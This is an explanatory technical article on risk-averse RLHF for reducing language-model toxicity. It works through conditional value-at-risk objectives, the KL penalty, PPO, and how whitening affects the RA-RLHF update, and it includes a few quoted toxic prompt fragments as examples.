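# Training language models on their worst outputs: conditional value-at-risk in RLHF for reducing toxicity

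## Why a model trained on average reward can still produce toxic text

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to raise the average score that a second model gives its text. That average can be high even when a small share of the text is toxic. Risk-averse RLHF is designed to address this by training on the worst-scoring fraction of outputs, whose average score is called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models, using GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea and used models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most of the direct evidence on the method comes from these two papers, and their models are small or mid-sized by current standards.

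### From next-token prediction to RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To generate a completion, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole completion *y* for a prompt *x*, written π(*y*|*x*), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Reinforcement learning calls π the *policy*. A *rollout* is a prompt together with one sampled completion, scored as a whole. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce many different completions, and a model that nearly always continues a sentence decently may occasionally continue it with a slur.

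After pretraining alone, a language model tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the correct name, then digresses into senators, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through RLHF and other later training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

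The first of RLHF's three stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model further on examples of the kind of text they want. Chaudhary and colleagues used only positive or non-toxic examples, so that reinforcement learning would start from a model that already tended to produce such text.

The second stage produces the *reward model*, which takes a rollout and returns a number. People are bad at giving consistent absolute grades, so they compare instead. In the experiments that set the pattern for language models, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers saw four completions of the same text and picked the best. Developers then fit the reward model *r* so that its scores predict the choices. For two completions the usual formula is

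$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If one text scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of such a reward model is arbitrary.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model generates completions for a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring completions more likely. Lambert describes RLHF today as one part of a longer sequence of post-training steps, alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. A program can't verify toxicity this way, so a person or a model has to judge it.

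### The KL penalty

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. If the objective contains nothing else, training tends to end in text that scores well and reads as nonsense. When Ziegler and colleagues trained on a positive-sentiment reward alone, the continuations collapsed into strings like "instantly easily easily easily". The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

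Here π_ref is the *reference model*, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over completions that the trained model samples, of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)). The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. It comes to the same thing to give every rollout the net score

$$G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

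and maximize the average of that. If the trained model makes some completion twenty times as likely as the reference model did, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the rollout loses 0.3 points. In practice implementations charge the penalty token by token, while the reward arrives once, at the end of the completion.

The KL penalty keeps a model's text readable, but whether the text is decent depends on the reward, as an accident at OpenAI showed. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which should have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the penalty still pulled the model toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the team found in the morning that the model produced nothing else, in good English, however innocent the opening.

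Choosing β is awkward, because a fixed value does not fix the drift: Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they chose a target distance and let a controller move β toward it, and Chaudhary and colleagues adopted the same rule:

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

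Suppose the target is 6 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) and the model has drifted 9 nats from the reference. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. This is the largest change possible in one update, but β doubles after 35 such updates. When the model is closer to the reference than the target, β falls and the reward has more influence on training.

### What PPO does

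Ziegler's and Chaudhary's work both use proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the third stage. The algorithm comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017). In each round, the model generates a new batch of texts, called rollouts. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected score from each point in a text, and a token's advantage measures how much better or worse the outcome was than that estimate. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

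PPO passes over each batch several times to learn more from it, but repeated steps on the same data can change the model so much that they damage it. To limit this, PPO's objective clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch was sampled. The objective doesn't improve further if the ratio rises above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε when it is negative. With the typical ε of 0.2, a token that started at 10% reaches these limits at 12% and 8%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit.

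Clipping and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both limit how much the model changes. Clipping limits how far a single update moves the model from its previous version. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and the KL penalty grows with the total distance from the reference model.

### Toxicity classifiers and toxic prompts

For toxicity, developers don't need to collect new comparisons, because classifiers trained on human-labeled comments already exist. One of these can serve directly as the reward model, with the sign set so that a higher reward means less toxic text. Chaudhary and colleagues used a public classifier, toxic-bert. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier done the same for sentiment, using a classifier's log odds that a review was positive as the reward. The log odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at even odds, 2.0 at a probability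 of 88%, and has no upper or lower limit.

In such a setup, human feedback, including its mistakes, comes only through the labels used to train the classifier. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) relied on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, and their own judgments of 100 GPT-2 outputs agreed with it 80% of the time. They also cite findings that detectors overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". A classifier with these biases puts harmless sentences among the lowest scores, which is a problem for any method that concentrates on those scores.

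To provoke toxic output reliably, researchers use *toxic-prefix prompts*: the opening of a toxic text, which the model has to continue. Toxic text is fairly rare online, so Gehman and colleagues deliberately oversampled it, taking 25,000 web sentences from each of four toxicity bands and cutting each sentence in half. Of the resulting 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 are toxic themselves, meaning that Perspective puts their probability of toxicity at 0.5 or more. Chaudhary and colleagues drew on this dataset, with prompts of up to 32 tokens and completions of 32, and on the Jigsaw collection of labeled comments, with prompts of up to 8 tokens and completions of up to 32. (A third task, completing movie reviews in a positive tone, has the same structure with sentiment in the place of toxicity.)

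One of the Jigsaw prompts is "YEC is a stupid, unthinking", which scores −3.60. A model trained with ordinary RLHF continued it with "rancid, hateful, and racist website" and similar text, for a score of −3.47. The example was picked from the worst prompts, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model trained on average reward can still continue a toxic prompt with more toxic text.

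Language models routinely produced toxic text before RLHF. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt from five models of the time. The chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 82% and 90% for toxic prompts, and still between 44% and 60% for non-toxic ones. In the human-written sentences from which the prompts were taken, the toxicity of the first half was almost unrelated to that of the second (a correlation of −0.08), whereas *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt. The same paper suggests that even 1 toxic output in 100 would be a serious problem for most applications.

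### Two models with the same average

Suppose we sample 100 outputs from each of two models. Every output from model A gets a reward of 2.0. For model B, 95 outputs get 2.4 and the other 5 get −5.6. B's total is 95 × 2.4 − 5 × 5.6 = 200, so both models average 2.0, and a developer who looks only at average reward cannot tell them apart.

A and B are very different products. If the scores are log odds of being non-toxic, the classifier gives each of A's outputs an 88% chance of being non-toxic. It gives 95 of B's outputs a 92% chance, but it gives the other five less than a 1% chance, which makes B unusable by the standard in *GLaM*.

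B's five bad outputs do lower its average reward, and raising all of their scores to 2.4 would lift the average by 0.4. But raising the scores of the 95 good outputs by about 0.42 each, so that harmless text scores as slightly more harmless, would lift it just as much. Apart from the KL penalty, both changes improve the objective equally, so good outputs can offset bad ones. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that cap the expected harmfulness of outputs.

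There is a fair objection to this, which is that Model B looks like a model whose training ended too early. For any single prompt, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β = 1, average-reward training carried to its optimum cuts the probability of a completion, relative to one that scores 8 points higher, to about 1/3,000 of what it was in the reference model. Such training would nearly eliminate B's bad outputs, provided β is not too high. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after 2 million rollouts, though more training largely closed it.

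The last reductions in toxicity are also the slowest, and Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. The algorithm directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it, which happens less often as the model improves. They tested this on a deliberately tiny problem, with a small model (DistilGPT2), the single prompt "This man is a", two-token completions, and a toxicity classifier as the reward. The completions were short enough to calculate the exact probability of producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning method cut that probability quickly and then hardly changed it. A method that also sought out low-scoring outputs to train against brought it much lower, yet all the methods reached nearly the same average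 reward. This experiment is much simpler than a deployed chatbot, but it shows the same pattern as Models A and B.

Failures on rare prompts also barely change the average reward. As Chaudhary and colleagues point out, most people send a language model innocuous prompts and a minority send toxic ones. Suppose 1 prompt in 200 is toxic, and a model scores −5.6 on every one of those and 2.4 on everything else. Its average is 2.36, so failing on every toxic prompt lowers the average by only 0.04 points, which a developer could easily take for noise. Yet a fault that appears once in a million queries appears a thousand times in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe throughout a small beta test and still produce dangerous output once it handles billions of requests.

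A developer can easily use the datasets above to train on a higher proportion of toxic prompts than users will send. This makes toxic prompts less rare in training, but high rewards on easy prompts can still offset low rewards on hard ones, because both count toward the same average.

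## Conditional value-at-risk as a training objective

Good outputs can offset bad ones in an average. CVaR leaves out the good ones by averaging only the worst fraction α of outcomes, where the *risk level* α is above 0 and at most 1. In finance, where CVaR is also called expected shortfall, analysts usually apply it to losses and average the largest ones. Higher rewards are better, so CVaR for rewards averages the lowest ones.

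### The quantile and the average below it

Let *Z* be the score of a random outcome, and let *F*(*z*) be the probability that the score is *z* or lower. The α-quantile, or value-at-risk, is the lowest score at which this probability reaches α:

$$q_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}$$

CVaR is the average of the scores at or below the quantile:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \le q_\alpha(Z)\big]$$

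Suppose the return (the total reward of one rollout) is equally likely to be any of the ten integers from −3 to 6, and α = 0.3. The cumulative probability *F* reaches 0.3 at −1, so the 0.3-quantile is −1. CVaR is the average of −3, −2 and −1, which is −2, while the mean of all ten returns is 1.5. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean, and at α = 0.1 or below, it equals the worst return, −3.

If the best return rises from 6 to 100, the mean jumps to 10.9 but CVaR stays at −2, so under CVaR a success can't make up for a failure. If instead the worst return falls from −3 to −30, CVaR drops to −11 but the quantile stays at −1. CVaR is therefore a more sensible training objective than the quantile, which marks where the bad outcomes begin but does not measure how bad they are.

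If training instead lifts the worst return from −3 to 3, CVaR rises only to −1, because the return of 0 joins −2 and −1 in the tail. Since the tail always contains the same share of outcomes, a model that no longer produces anything toxic still has a worst 30%, and training will continue to raise the returns of those harmless outputs.

Models A and B from the previous section have the same average reward but different CVaRs. At α = 0.05, model A has a CVaR of 2.0 and model B has a CVaR of −5.6, because 5 in 100 of model B's outputs score −5.6 and the rest score 2.4.

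At α = 0.1, however, the definition above gives the wrong answer for B. Only 5% of B's outputs score below 2.4, so the 0.1-quantile is 2.4. Every output scores 2.4 or less, which makes the "tail" the whole distribution and its average 2.0. The sensible calculation takes the five bad outputs and only as many of the others as it needs to fill 10%, which gives (5 × (−5.6) + 5 × 2.4)/10 = −1.6. Liu and colleagues use a form in their proofs that does this automatically, by averaging all the quantiles from 0 up to α:

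$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(Z)\,du$$

Exact ties between rewards are rare when the reward is a classifier's log odds, but they would be common if the reward were, say, a grade from 1 to 10. Programs mostly avoid the problem by averaging a fixed number of the lowest rewards. To evaluate a model, Liu and colleagues sample 64 completions of a prompt and average the lowest 64α rewards, rounding that number up, so they average 13 rewards at α = 0.2.

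### The Rockafellar–Uryasev form

To average the tail one has to know where it begins, and that point moves whenever the model changes. In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that treats the threshold as one more quantity to optimize. For rewards, Liu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

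The subscript plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so (η − *Z*)₊ is the amount by which an outcome falls short of η, or zero if it doesn't.

The best η turns out to be the quantile. Suppose we raise η by a tiny amount *d*. The first term grows by *d*. Every outcome below η now falls short by *d* more, so the term we subtract grows by *d* times P(*Z* ≤ η)/α. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

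$$1 - \frac{P(Z \le \eta)}{\alpha}$$

The slope of the objective with respect to η is positive while less than a fraction α of outcomes lies below η and negative once more than α does, so the maximum is at the α-quantile. At that point, the average shortfall over all outcomes is α times the gap between the quantile and the tail average. Dividing by α gives the gap, and subtracting the gap from the quantile gives the tail average, which is CVaR.

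For the ten returns from −3 to 6, with α = 0.3:

| η | Sum of the shortfalls | Average shortfall ÷ 0.3 | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.33 | −2.33 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | **−2** |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | **−2** |
| 1 | 10 | 3.33 | −2.33 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | −3 |

The maximum is −2, the same CVaR as before. The expression is flat between −1 and 0 because exactly three of the ten returns lie below any threshold in that gap, and the quantile is the lowest of these equally good thresholds. The formula also works when returns are tied. For model B at α = 0.1, the best η is 2.4 and the average shortfall is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, so the CVaR is 2.4 − 0.4/0.1 = −1.6.

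This form is convenient for training because CVaR is its maximum over all thresholds η, so a badly chosen η can only underestimate CVaR. Optimizing the model with a rough estimate of η therefore raises a lower bound on CVaR, and a better estimate brings that bound closer to the true value. Liu and colleagues use this form to train a small network that predicts η, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues find the tail by sorting the rollouts in a batch.

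### CVaR as a worst-case reweighting

CVaR is also an ordinary mean under different probabilities. The probability of each outcome in the worst fraction α is multiplied by 1/α, and all other probabilities are set to zero. In the running example, the probabilities of −3, −2 and −1 each rise from 10% to 33.3%, and the mean becomes −2. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) use this formulation in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, where they work on mazes, driving and the allocation of computing resources. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted their method from that paper.

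No other reweighting with the same limit does more damage. Imagine an adversary who may change how often each outcome occurs, but may not make any outcome more than 1/α times as frequent as it was. In symbols, the adversary picks a weight *w* for every outcome:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}[w Z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\; \mathbb{E}[w] = 1$$

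The adversary's best plan is to put as much probability as the limit allows on the worst outcome, then on the next worst, and so on until no probability is left. At α = 0.25 the limit is a factor of 4, so −3 gets 40%, −2 gets 40% and −1 gets the remaining 20%, for an average of −2.2. Greenberg and colleagues credit Chow and colleagues (2015) with the general result that optimizing CVaR is equivalent to robust optimization, which maximizes the mean under the worst conditions in a given set.

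This reading helps explain what a given α protects against. The model from the previous section scores −5.6 on toxic prompts, which make up 1 prompt in 200, and 2.4 on everything else. Its mean is 2.36. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2.0, which is the average it would get if toxic prompts became ten times as common and made up 5% of the traffic. At α = 0.005, the adversary can make every prompt toxic, so CVaR is −5.6.

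Whatever the value of α, reweighting can only emphasize kinds of prompts that already occur in the training data, so a high CVaR is not evidence that the model can handle attacks missing from that data.

### Pooled and per-prompt tails

So far *Z* has been the score of "an outcome", but a rollout is random in two ways: a prompt arrives, and the model then draws one of many possible completions. It matters a good deal whether α refers to both kinds of chance or only to the second. The pooled objective ranks all rollouts together:

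$$J_{\text{pooled}} = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(x,y)\big), \qquad x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)$$

where *D* is the collection of prompts. The per-prompt objective computes a separate CVaR for the completions of each prompt and then averages over prompts:

$$J_{\text{per-prompt}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(x,y)\,\big|\,x\big)\Big]$$

Chaudhary and colleagues train on a pooled tail. Their algorithm, RA-RLHF (risk-averse RLHF), generates one completion for each sampled prompt and ranks the whole batch. With their batch size of 128 and the α = 0.2 they used for the Jigsaw comments, the final tail is the 26 worst rollouts. Greenberg and colleagues' objective is pooled in the same sense, since it covers both the agent's actions and the conditions it meets, such as the time of day when a car is driving.

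Liu and colleagues state the per-prompt objective and draw 32 completions for each of 8 prompts in training. They also present it as the objective that Chaudhary and colleagues optimize, but this doesn't match the algorithm in the earlier paper. One completion per prompt isn't enough to estimate the per-prompt objective, because the worst tenth of a single completion is that completion, so averaging over the prompts gives the ordinary mean reward.

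A small example shows how far apart the two objectives can be. For prompt A the model produces nine outputs that score 4 and one that scores 0. For prompt B it produces five that score −3 and five that score −1. With α = 0.1 the pooled tail is the worst 2 of the 20 outputs, and both are B's, at −3. The per-prompt tail is the worst output of each prompt, 0 for A and −3 for B. The table gives both objectives for this model and after two possible improvements:

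| Model | Pooled CVaR | Per-prompt CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| As described | −3 | −1.5 |
| A's one failure rises from 0 to 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| B's five worst outputs rise from −3 to −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

At α = 0.1, the pooled objective does not reward fixing A's failure as long as B's outputs stay this bad. All ten of B's outputs score below that failure, so it would enter the pooled tail only if α were above 0.5.

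The per-prompt objective is good at finding the occasional bad draw on a prompt that the model usually handles well, but it has a weakness too. It doesn't give extra weight to prompts that the model handles badly throughout, which the pooled tail is good at finding. In the earlier example of a model that fails on every toxic prompt, all the scores within each prompt are equal. The CVaR of each prompt is therefore its mean, and the objective is 2.36 for every value of α, the same as in ordinary RLHF.

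Pooling can be justified for toxic-prefix prompts, since Chaudhary and colleagues say they want training to focus on hazardous prompts. Toxic examples make up 30% of their Jigsaw training set, or about 38 in a batch of 128, more than enough to fill the 26 places in the tail. An innocent prompt that occasionally leads to a mildly rude completion would rarely be included. Pooling also makes the method more sensitive to a biased classifier. If the classifier gives a low score to any text that mentions a minority identity, such prompts can stay in the pooled tail however harmless their completions are, whereas the per-prompt objective would give them no more weight than any other prompt.

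Numbers from the two objectives are not comparable. Pooled CVaR is never higher than per-prompt CVaR for the same model and α, because an adversary who can shift weight between prompts as well as between completions can do at least as much damage as one who can shift it only between completions. Liu and colleagues ran the published RA-RLHF code as a baseline and scored it on per-prompt tails. If that code follows the published algorithm, they tested the baseline on a different objective from the one it was trained for, which may account for part of any gap in scores.

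### Where the KL penalty goes

Whichever tail one chooses, there is still the question of what to rank. Liu and colleagues put the KL penalty inside the risk measure: the score *Z* is the net score *G* = *r* − β log(π/π_ref), so the tail contains the rollouts with the lowest net scores. Chaudhary and colleagues, in the algorithm as they describe it, rank by the reward alone, keep the worst rollouts, and charge the penalty on those. (In a checklist at the end of their paper they explain that risk should cover the reward and the KL term together, which fits the formula of Liu and colleagues better than their own ranking step.)

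Ranking completions by reward can select different text from ranking them by net score. With β = 0.2, suppose one completion is mildly toxic, with a reward of −1, and the trained model is just as likely to write it as the reference model. Its net score is also −1. Another completion is harmless and has a reward of 1, but it is stilted and has a log ratio of 15, which over 32 tokens means that each token became about 1.6 times as likely on average. Its net score is 1 − 0.2 × 15 = −2, so it ranks below the toxic completion by net score despite its higher reward.

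If the penalty for drifting from the reference model is included in the reward before the tail is selected, part of the tail may be text that is merely far from the reference model, and α no longer refers to toxicity alone. If the penalty is applied after selection, the tail is the text the classifier scores worst, but at α = 0.2 four-fifths of the rollouts receive no penalty. A completion that the classifier scores highly but no person would write stays out of the tail however far it has drifted. This risk is limited because the algorithm doesn't reward such a completion either, and the penalty on the other rollouts acts on the same network. Chaudhary and colleagues also adjust β using only the rollouts they keep. Training tends to make low-reward text rarer than it was in the reference model, so those rollouts may well show less drift than the batch as a whole, and the controller would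 then set β too low.

Putting the penalty inside also raises the net score of some completions. When the trained model is less likely than the reference model to write a completion, the logarithm is negative, so subtracting the penalty adds to the score. Suppose a prompt has two possible completions, with rewards of 2 and −2, and the reference model writes each half the time. With β = 1, the policy that maximizes the average net score writes the good one 98.2% of the time and the bad one 1.8% of the time. Both completions then have a net score of 1.325, which is 2 − 0.675 for the good one and −2 + 3.325 for the bad one.

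The equality holds in general. Substituting the known form of the optimal policy, π* ∝ π_ref e^(r/β), into the net score cancels the reward, so every completion of a given prompt has the same *G*. The optimal policy's CVaR therefore equals its mean. Any other policy has a lower mean, and its CVaR is at most that mean. So the policy that maximizes average net score also maximizes the per-prompt CVaR of net score at every α.

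When the penalty is inside the CVaR, unlimited training of a network that could represent any policy would in principle give the same model at every risk level α, the one ordinary RLHF aims for. Liu and colleagues found that their trained model's worst outputs do change with α, which suggests that training stopped short of this optimum or that the network could not represent it. The risk level matters because it determines which errors a limited amount of training removes first. The proof doesn't carry over directly to RA-RLHF, which ranks completions without counting their drift.

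## Updating the model on its worst-scoring outputs

To raise CVaR, a training algorithm needs its gradient: the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises CVaR fastest. For the ordinary average, this is the standard policy gradient:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[Z] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

The algorithm samples rollouts and makes each one more likely if its return *Z* is above a baseline *b*, and less likely if it is below. Any constant works as the baseline because the probabilities of all completions sum to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero. A good choice of *b*, such as a critic's estimate, only makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The CVaR gradient has a similar formula, but its baseline cannot be chosen freely.

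### Deriving the CVaR gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the formula for returns that vary continuously. Let *f*(*z*) be the probability density of the return under the current model, and *q* its α-quantile. Two equations describe the tail, one for its average and one for its size:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{q} z\,f(z)\,dz, \qquad \int_{-\infty}^{q} f(z)\,dz = \alpha$$

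A change in the parameters alters the density *f* and also moves the quantile *q*, so the derivative of CVaR has two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\int_{-\infty}^{q} z\,\nabla f(z)\,dz + q\,f(q)\,\nabla q\right]$$

The second term looks awkward, since nobody knows how fast the quantile moves. But the tail always has size α, so the derivative of the second equation is zero, which gives

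$$f(q)\,\nabla q = -\int_{-\infty}^{q} \nabla f(z)\,dz$$

Substituting this removes ∇*q* and leaves (*z* − *q*) where *z* stood before. The last step uses the identity ∇*f* = *f* ∇ log *f* to turn the integral back into an average over the tail. For a language model, the probability of the completion takes the place of the density of the return:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - q)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\,\big|\,Z \le q\big]$$

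To estimate this from a batch of *N* rollouts, one sorts the returns, takes the ⌈α*N*⌉-th lowest as the estimated quantile q̂, and computes

$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,Z_i \le \hat q} (Z_i - \hat q)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i|x_i)$$

Greenberg and colleagues restate this estimator with an extra factor to account for rollouts drawn from a different distribution, and Chaudhary and colleagues quote their version.

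The Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives the same gradient. Its derivative with respect to the threshold η is zero when η is at its best value, so one can differentiate with respect to the model's parameters as if η were fixed.

### Why the quantile is subtracted

In the running example of ten returns from −3 to 6 with α = 0.3, the estimated quantile is −1 and α*N* is 3. The three worst rollouts therefore get weights of −2/3, −1/3 and 0, and the other seven do not enter the sum.

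Each weight reflects the difference between a bad outcome's score and the score of the outcome that would replace it in the tail. For example, at α = 0.25, CVaR is −2.2 and the tail contains only half of the probability at −1. If the model becomes one percentage point less likely to produce an output that scores −3, another point of the −1 outcomes enters the tail to keep its total at 25%. CVaR then rises by 0.01 × 2/0.25 = 0.08, to −2.12. The increase is the same whether the freed point goes to an output that scores 6 or to one that scores −1.

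The CVaR gradient lowers the probability of bad outputs without favoring any particular replacement. Good outputs gain only because probabilities must sum to 1. If the ten returns belong to ten equally likely completions of one prompt, each with its own adjustable parameter, a small step along the estimated gradient at α = 0.3 lowers the probabilities of the completions that score −3 and −2 and raises the other eight equally. The completion that scores 6 gains no more than the one that scores −1, whereas ordinary policy gradient would raise the probability of the 6 most.

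Tamar and colleagues show that keeping only the worst rollouts and applying the ordinary policy gradient to them can move the model in the wrong direction. In their example, the return is normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and α is 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises CVaR by 1, so the true gradient is always 1. If the quantile is not subtracted from each return, the estimate is about 1 − 0.8θ, which has the wrong sign once θ is above 1.25. (The paper's appendix mistakenly has a plus sign here and puts the reversal below −1.25.) When most scores in the tail are positive, this naive update makes those outputs more likely, although they are the worst the model produces. Log odds of being non-toxic are positive for harmless text, so the naive update would fail in this way once the tail had become mostly harmless.

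With the quantile in place, the method learned sensible behavior in Tetris. Tamar and colleagues changed the scoring so that clearing four lines at once earned 16 points and clearing one earned 1, which encouraged leaving a deep gap and waiting for the right piece. They trained one controller on the average score and another on CVaR at α = 0.05. The second scored lower on average but did better in its worst games, and it was less likely to create deep gaps.

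### One iteration of RA-RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues built RA-RLHF on TRL, a library for reinforcement learning on language models. With their settings for the Jigsaw comments, one iteration in the last phase of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws 128 prompts, and the model writes one completion for each.
2. The toxicity classifier scores every rollout.
3. The program sorts the rollouts by score and keeps the *B*₀ lowest: 26 at α = 0.2, although early in training *B*₀ is the full 128.
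4. PPO makes four passes over the kept rollouts and updates both the policy and the critic.
5. The controller compares the drift of the kept rollouts with its target and adjusts β.

The other 102 rollouts have no further influence on the model. A run has 288 such iterations, or 1,152 gradient steps.

The critic in step 4 is a *value head*, a small extra layer on the same network that generates the text. PPO uses the rewards and the critic's estimates to calculate an advantage for every token. It then *whitens* the advantages, rescaling them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Training updates the model to reduce a weighted sum of the policy loss and the critic's squared error.

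This update uses a different baseline from the CVaR gradient, which subtracts the quantile. Chaudhary and colleagues call their selection of the lowest returns a simplified approach, and their stated objective is the average net reward of the kept rollouts, with no quantile subtracted. RA-RLHF still avoids the naive update that Tamar and colleagues warn about, because its critic and whitening step do subtract a baseline, though not the quantile.

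### What whitening does to the kept rollouts

Whitening is a standard part of PPO for language models. *ppo norm* (2023), a note on the algorithm's normalization steps, describes the policy loss as a function of whitened advantages. It also describes a separate option that rescales the rewards but preserves their mean. Whitening normally subtracts the mean from the advantages, as the whitening function does by default in a copy of TRL's code on Hugging Face.

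This does little harm in ordinary RLHF, because the batch contains both good and bad rollouts and the mean lies between them. In RA-RLHF, PPO receives a batch of only the worst rollouts, and some of them will be above the mean of that batch.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. It assumes that the three kept returns are −3, −2 and −1, that each rollout has a single advantage, and that the critic predicts the same value for all three. Whitening removes that common value. The returns have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the whitened advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The table divides them by three, the number of kept rollouts, to make them comparable with the CVaR weights. The last column shows the result of whitening all ten returns before discarding seven.

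| Return | CVaR gradient | Whitened after discarding | Whitened before discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| −2 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.41 |
| −1 | 0 | **+0.41** | −0.29 |

The CVaR gradient gives zero weight to the output that scores −1, but after whitening, PPO reinforces that output as strongly as it discourages the one that scores −3. In the example of ten completions with separate parameters, a small step would move probability from the −3 output to the −1 output and leave the probabilities of the other eight unchanged, including the one that scores 6.

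Replacing a −3 with a −1 is still an improvement because it raises CVaR, and if the −1 later becomes one of the worst outputs, training will discourage it too. In the bell-curve example of Tamar and colleagues, subtracting the tail's mean instead of the quantile gives a gradient of 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36, which has the right sign but is only about a third as large as it should be. In these two examples, whitening weakens the update without reversing it.

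The risk is greater when the rollouts come from different prompts, as they do in RA-RLHF. Suppose the −3 and the −2 are continuations of toxic prompts, and the −1 is a rare bad continuation of an innocent prompt on which the model usually scores 3. If the critic predicts the same return for all three prompts, PPO makes the −1 continuation more likely. A critic that predicts 3 for the innocent prompt would prevent this. The −1 continuation would then have an advantage of −4 before whitening, which is lower than the other two advantages if the critic predicts those returns correctly.

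Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between returns. Returns of 1.98, 1.99 and 2.00 produce the same whitened advantages as −3, −2 and −1, whereas the CVaR weights shrink with the differences and would be a hundred times smaller for the first set. Once the worst outputs all score about the same, PPO can therefore end up training on noise in the classifier.

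All of this is calculated from the procedure in the paper's appendix, not measured, and the released code may differ. In actual training, advantages also vary by token and include the KL penalty. Chaudhary and colleagues varied the risk level and schedule in their hyperparameter tests, but not the normalization, so the size of the effect is unknown.

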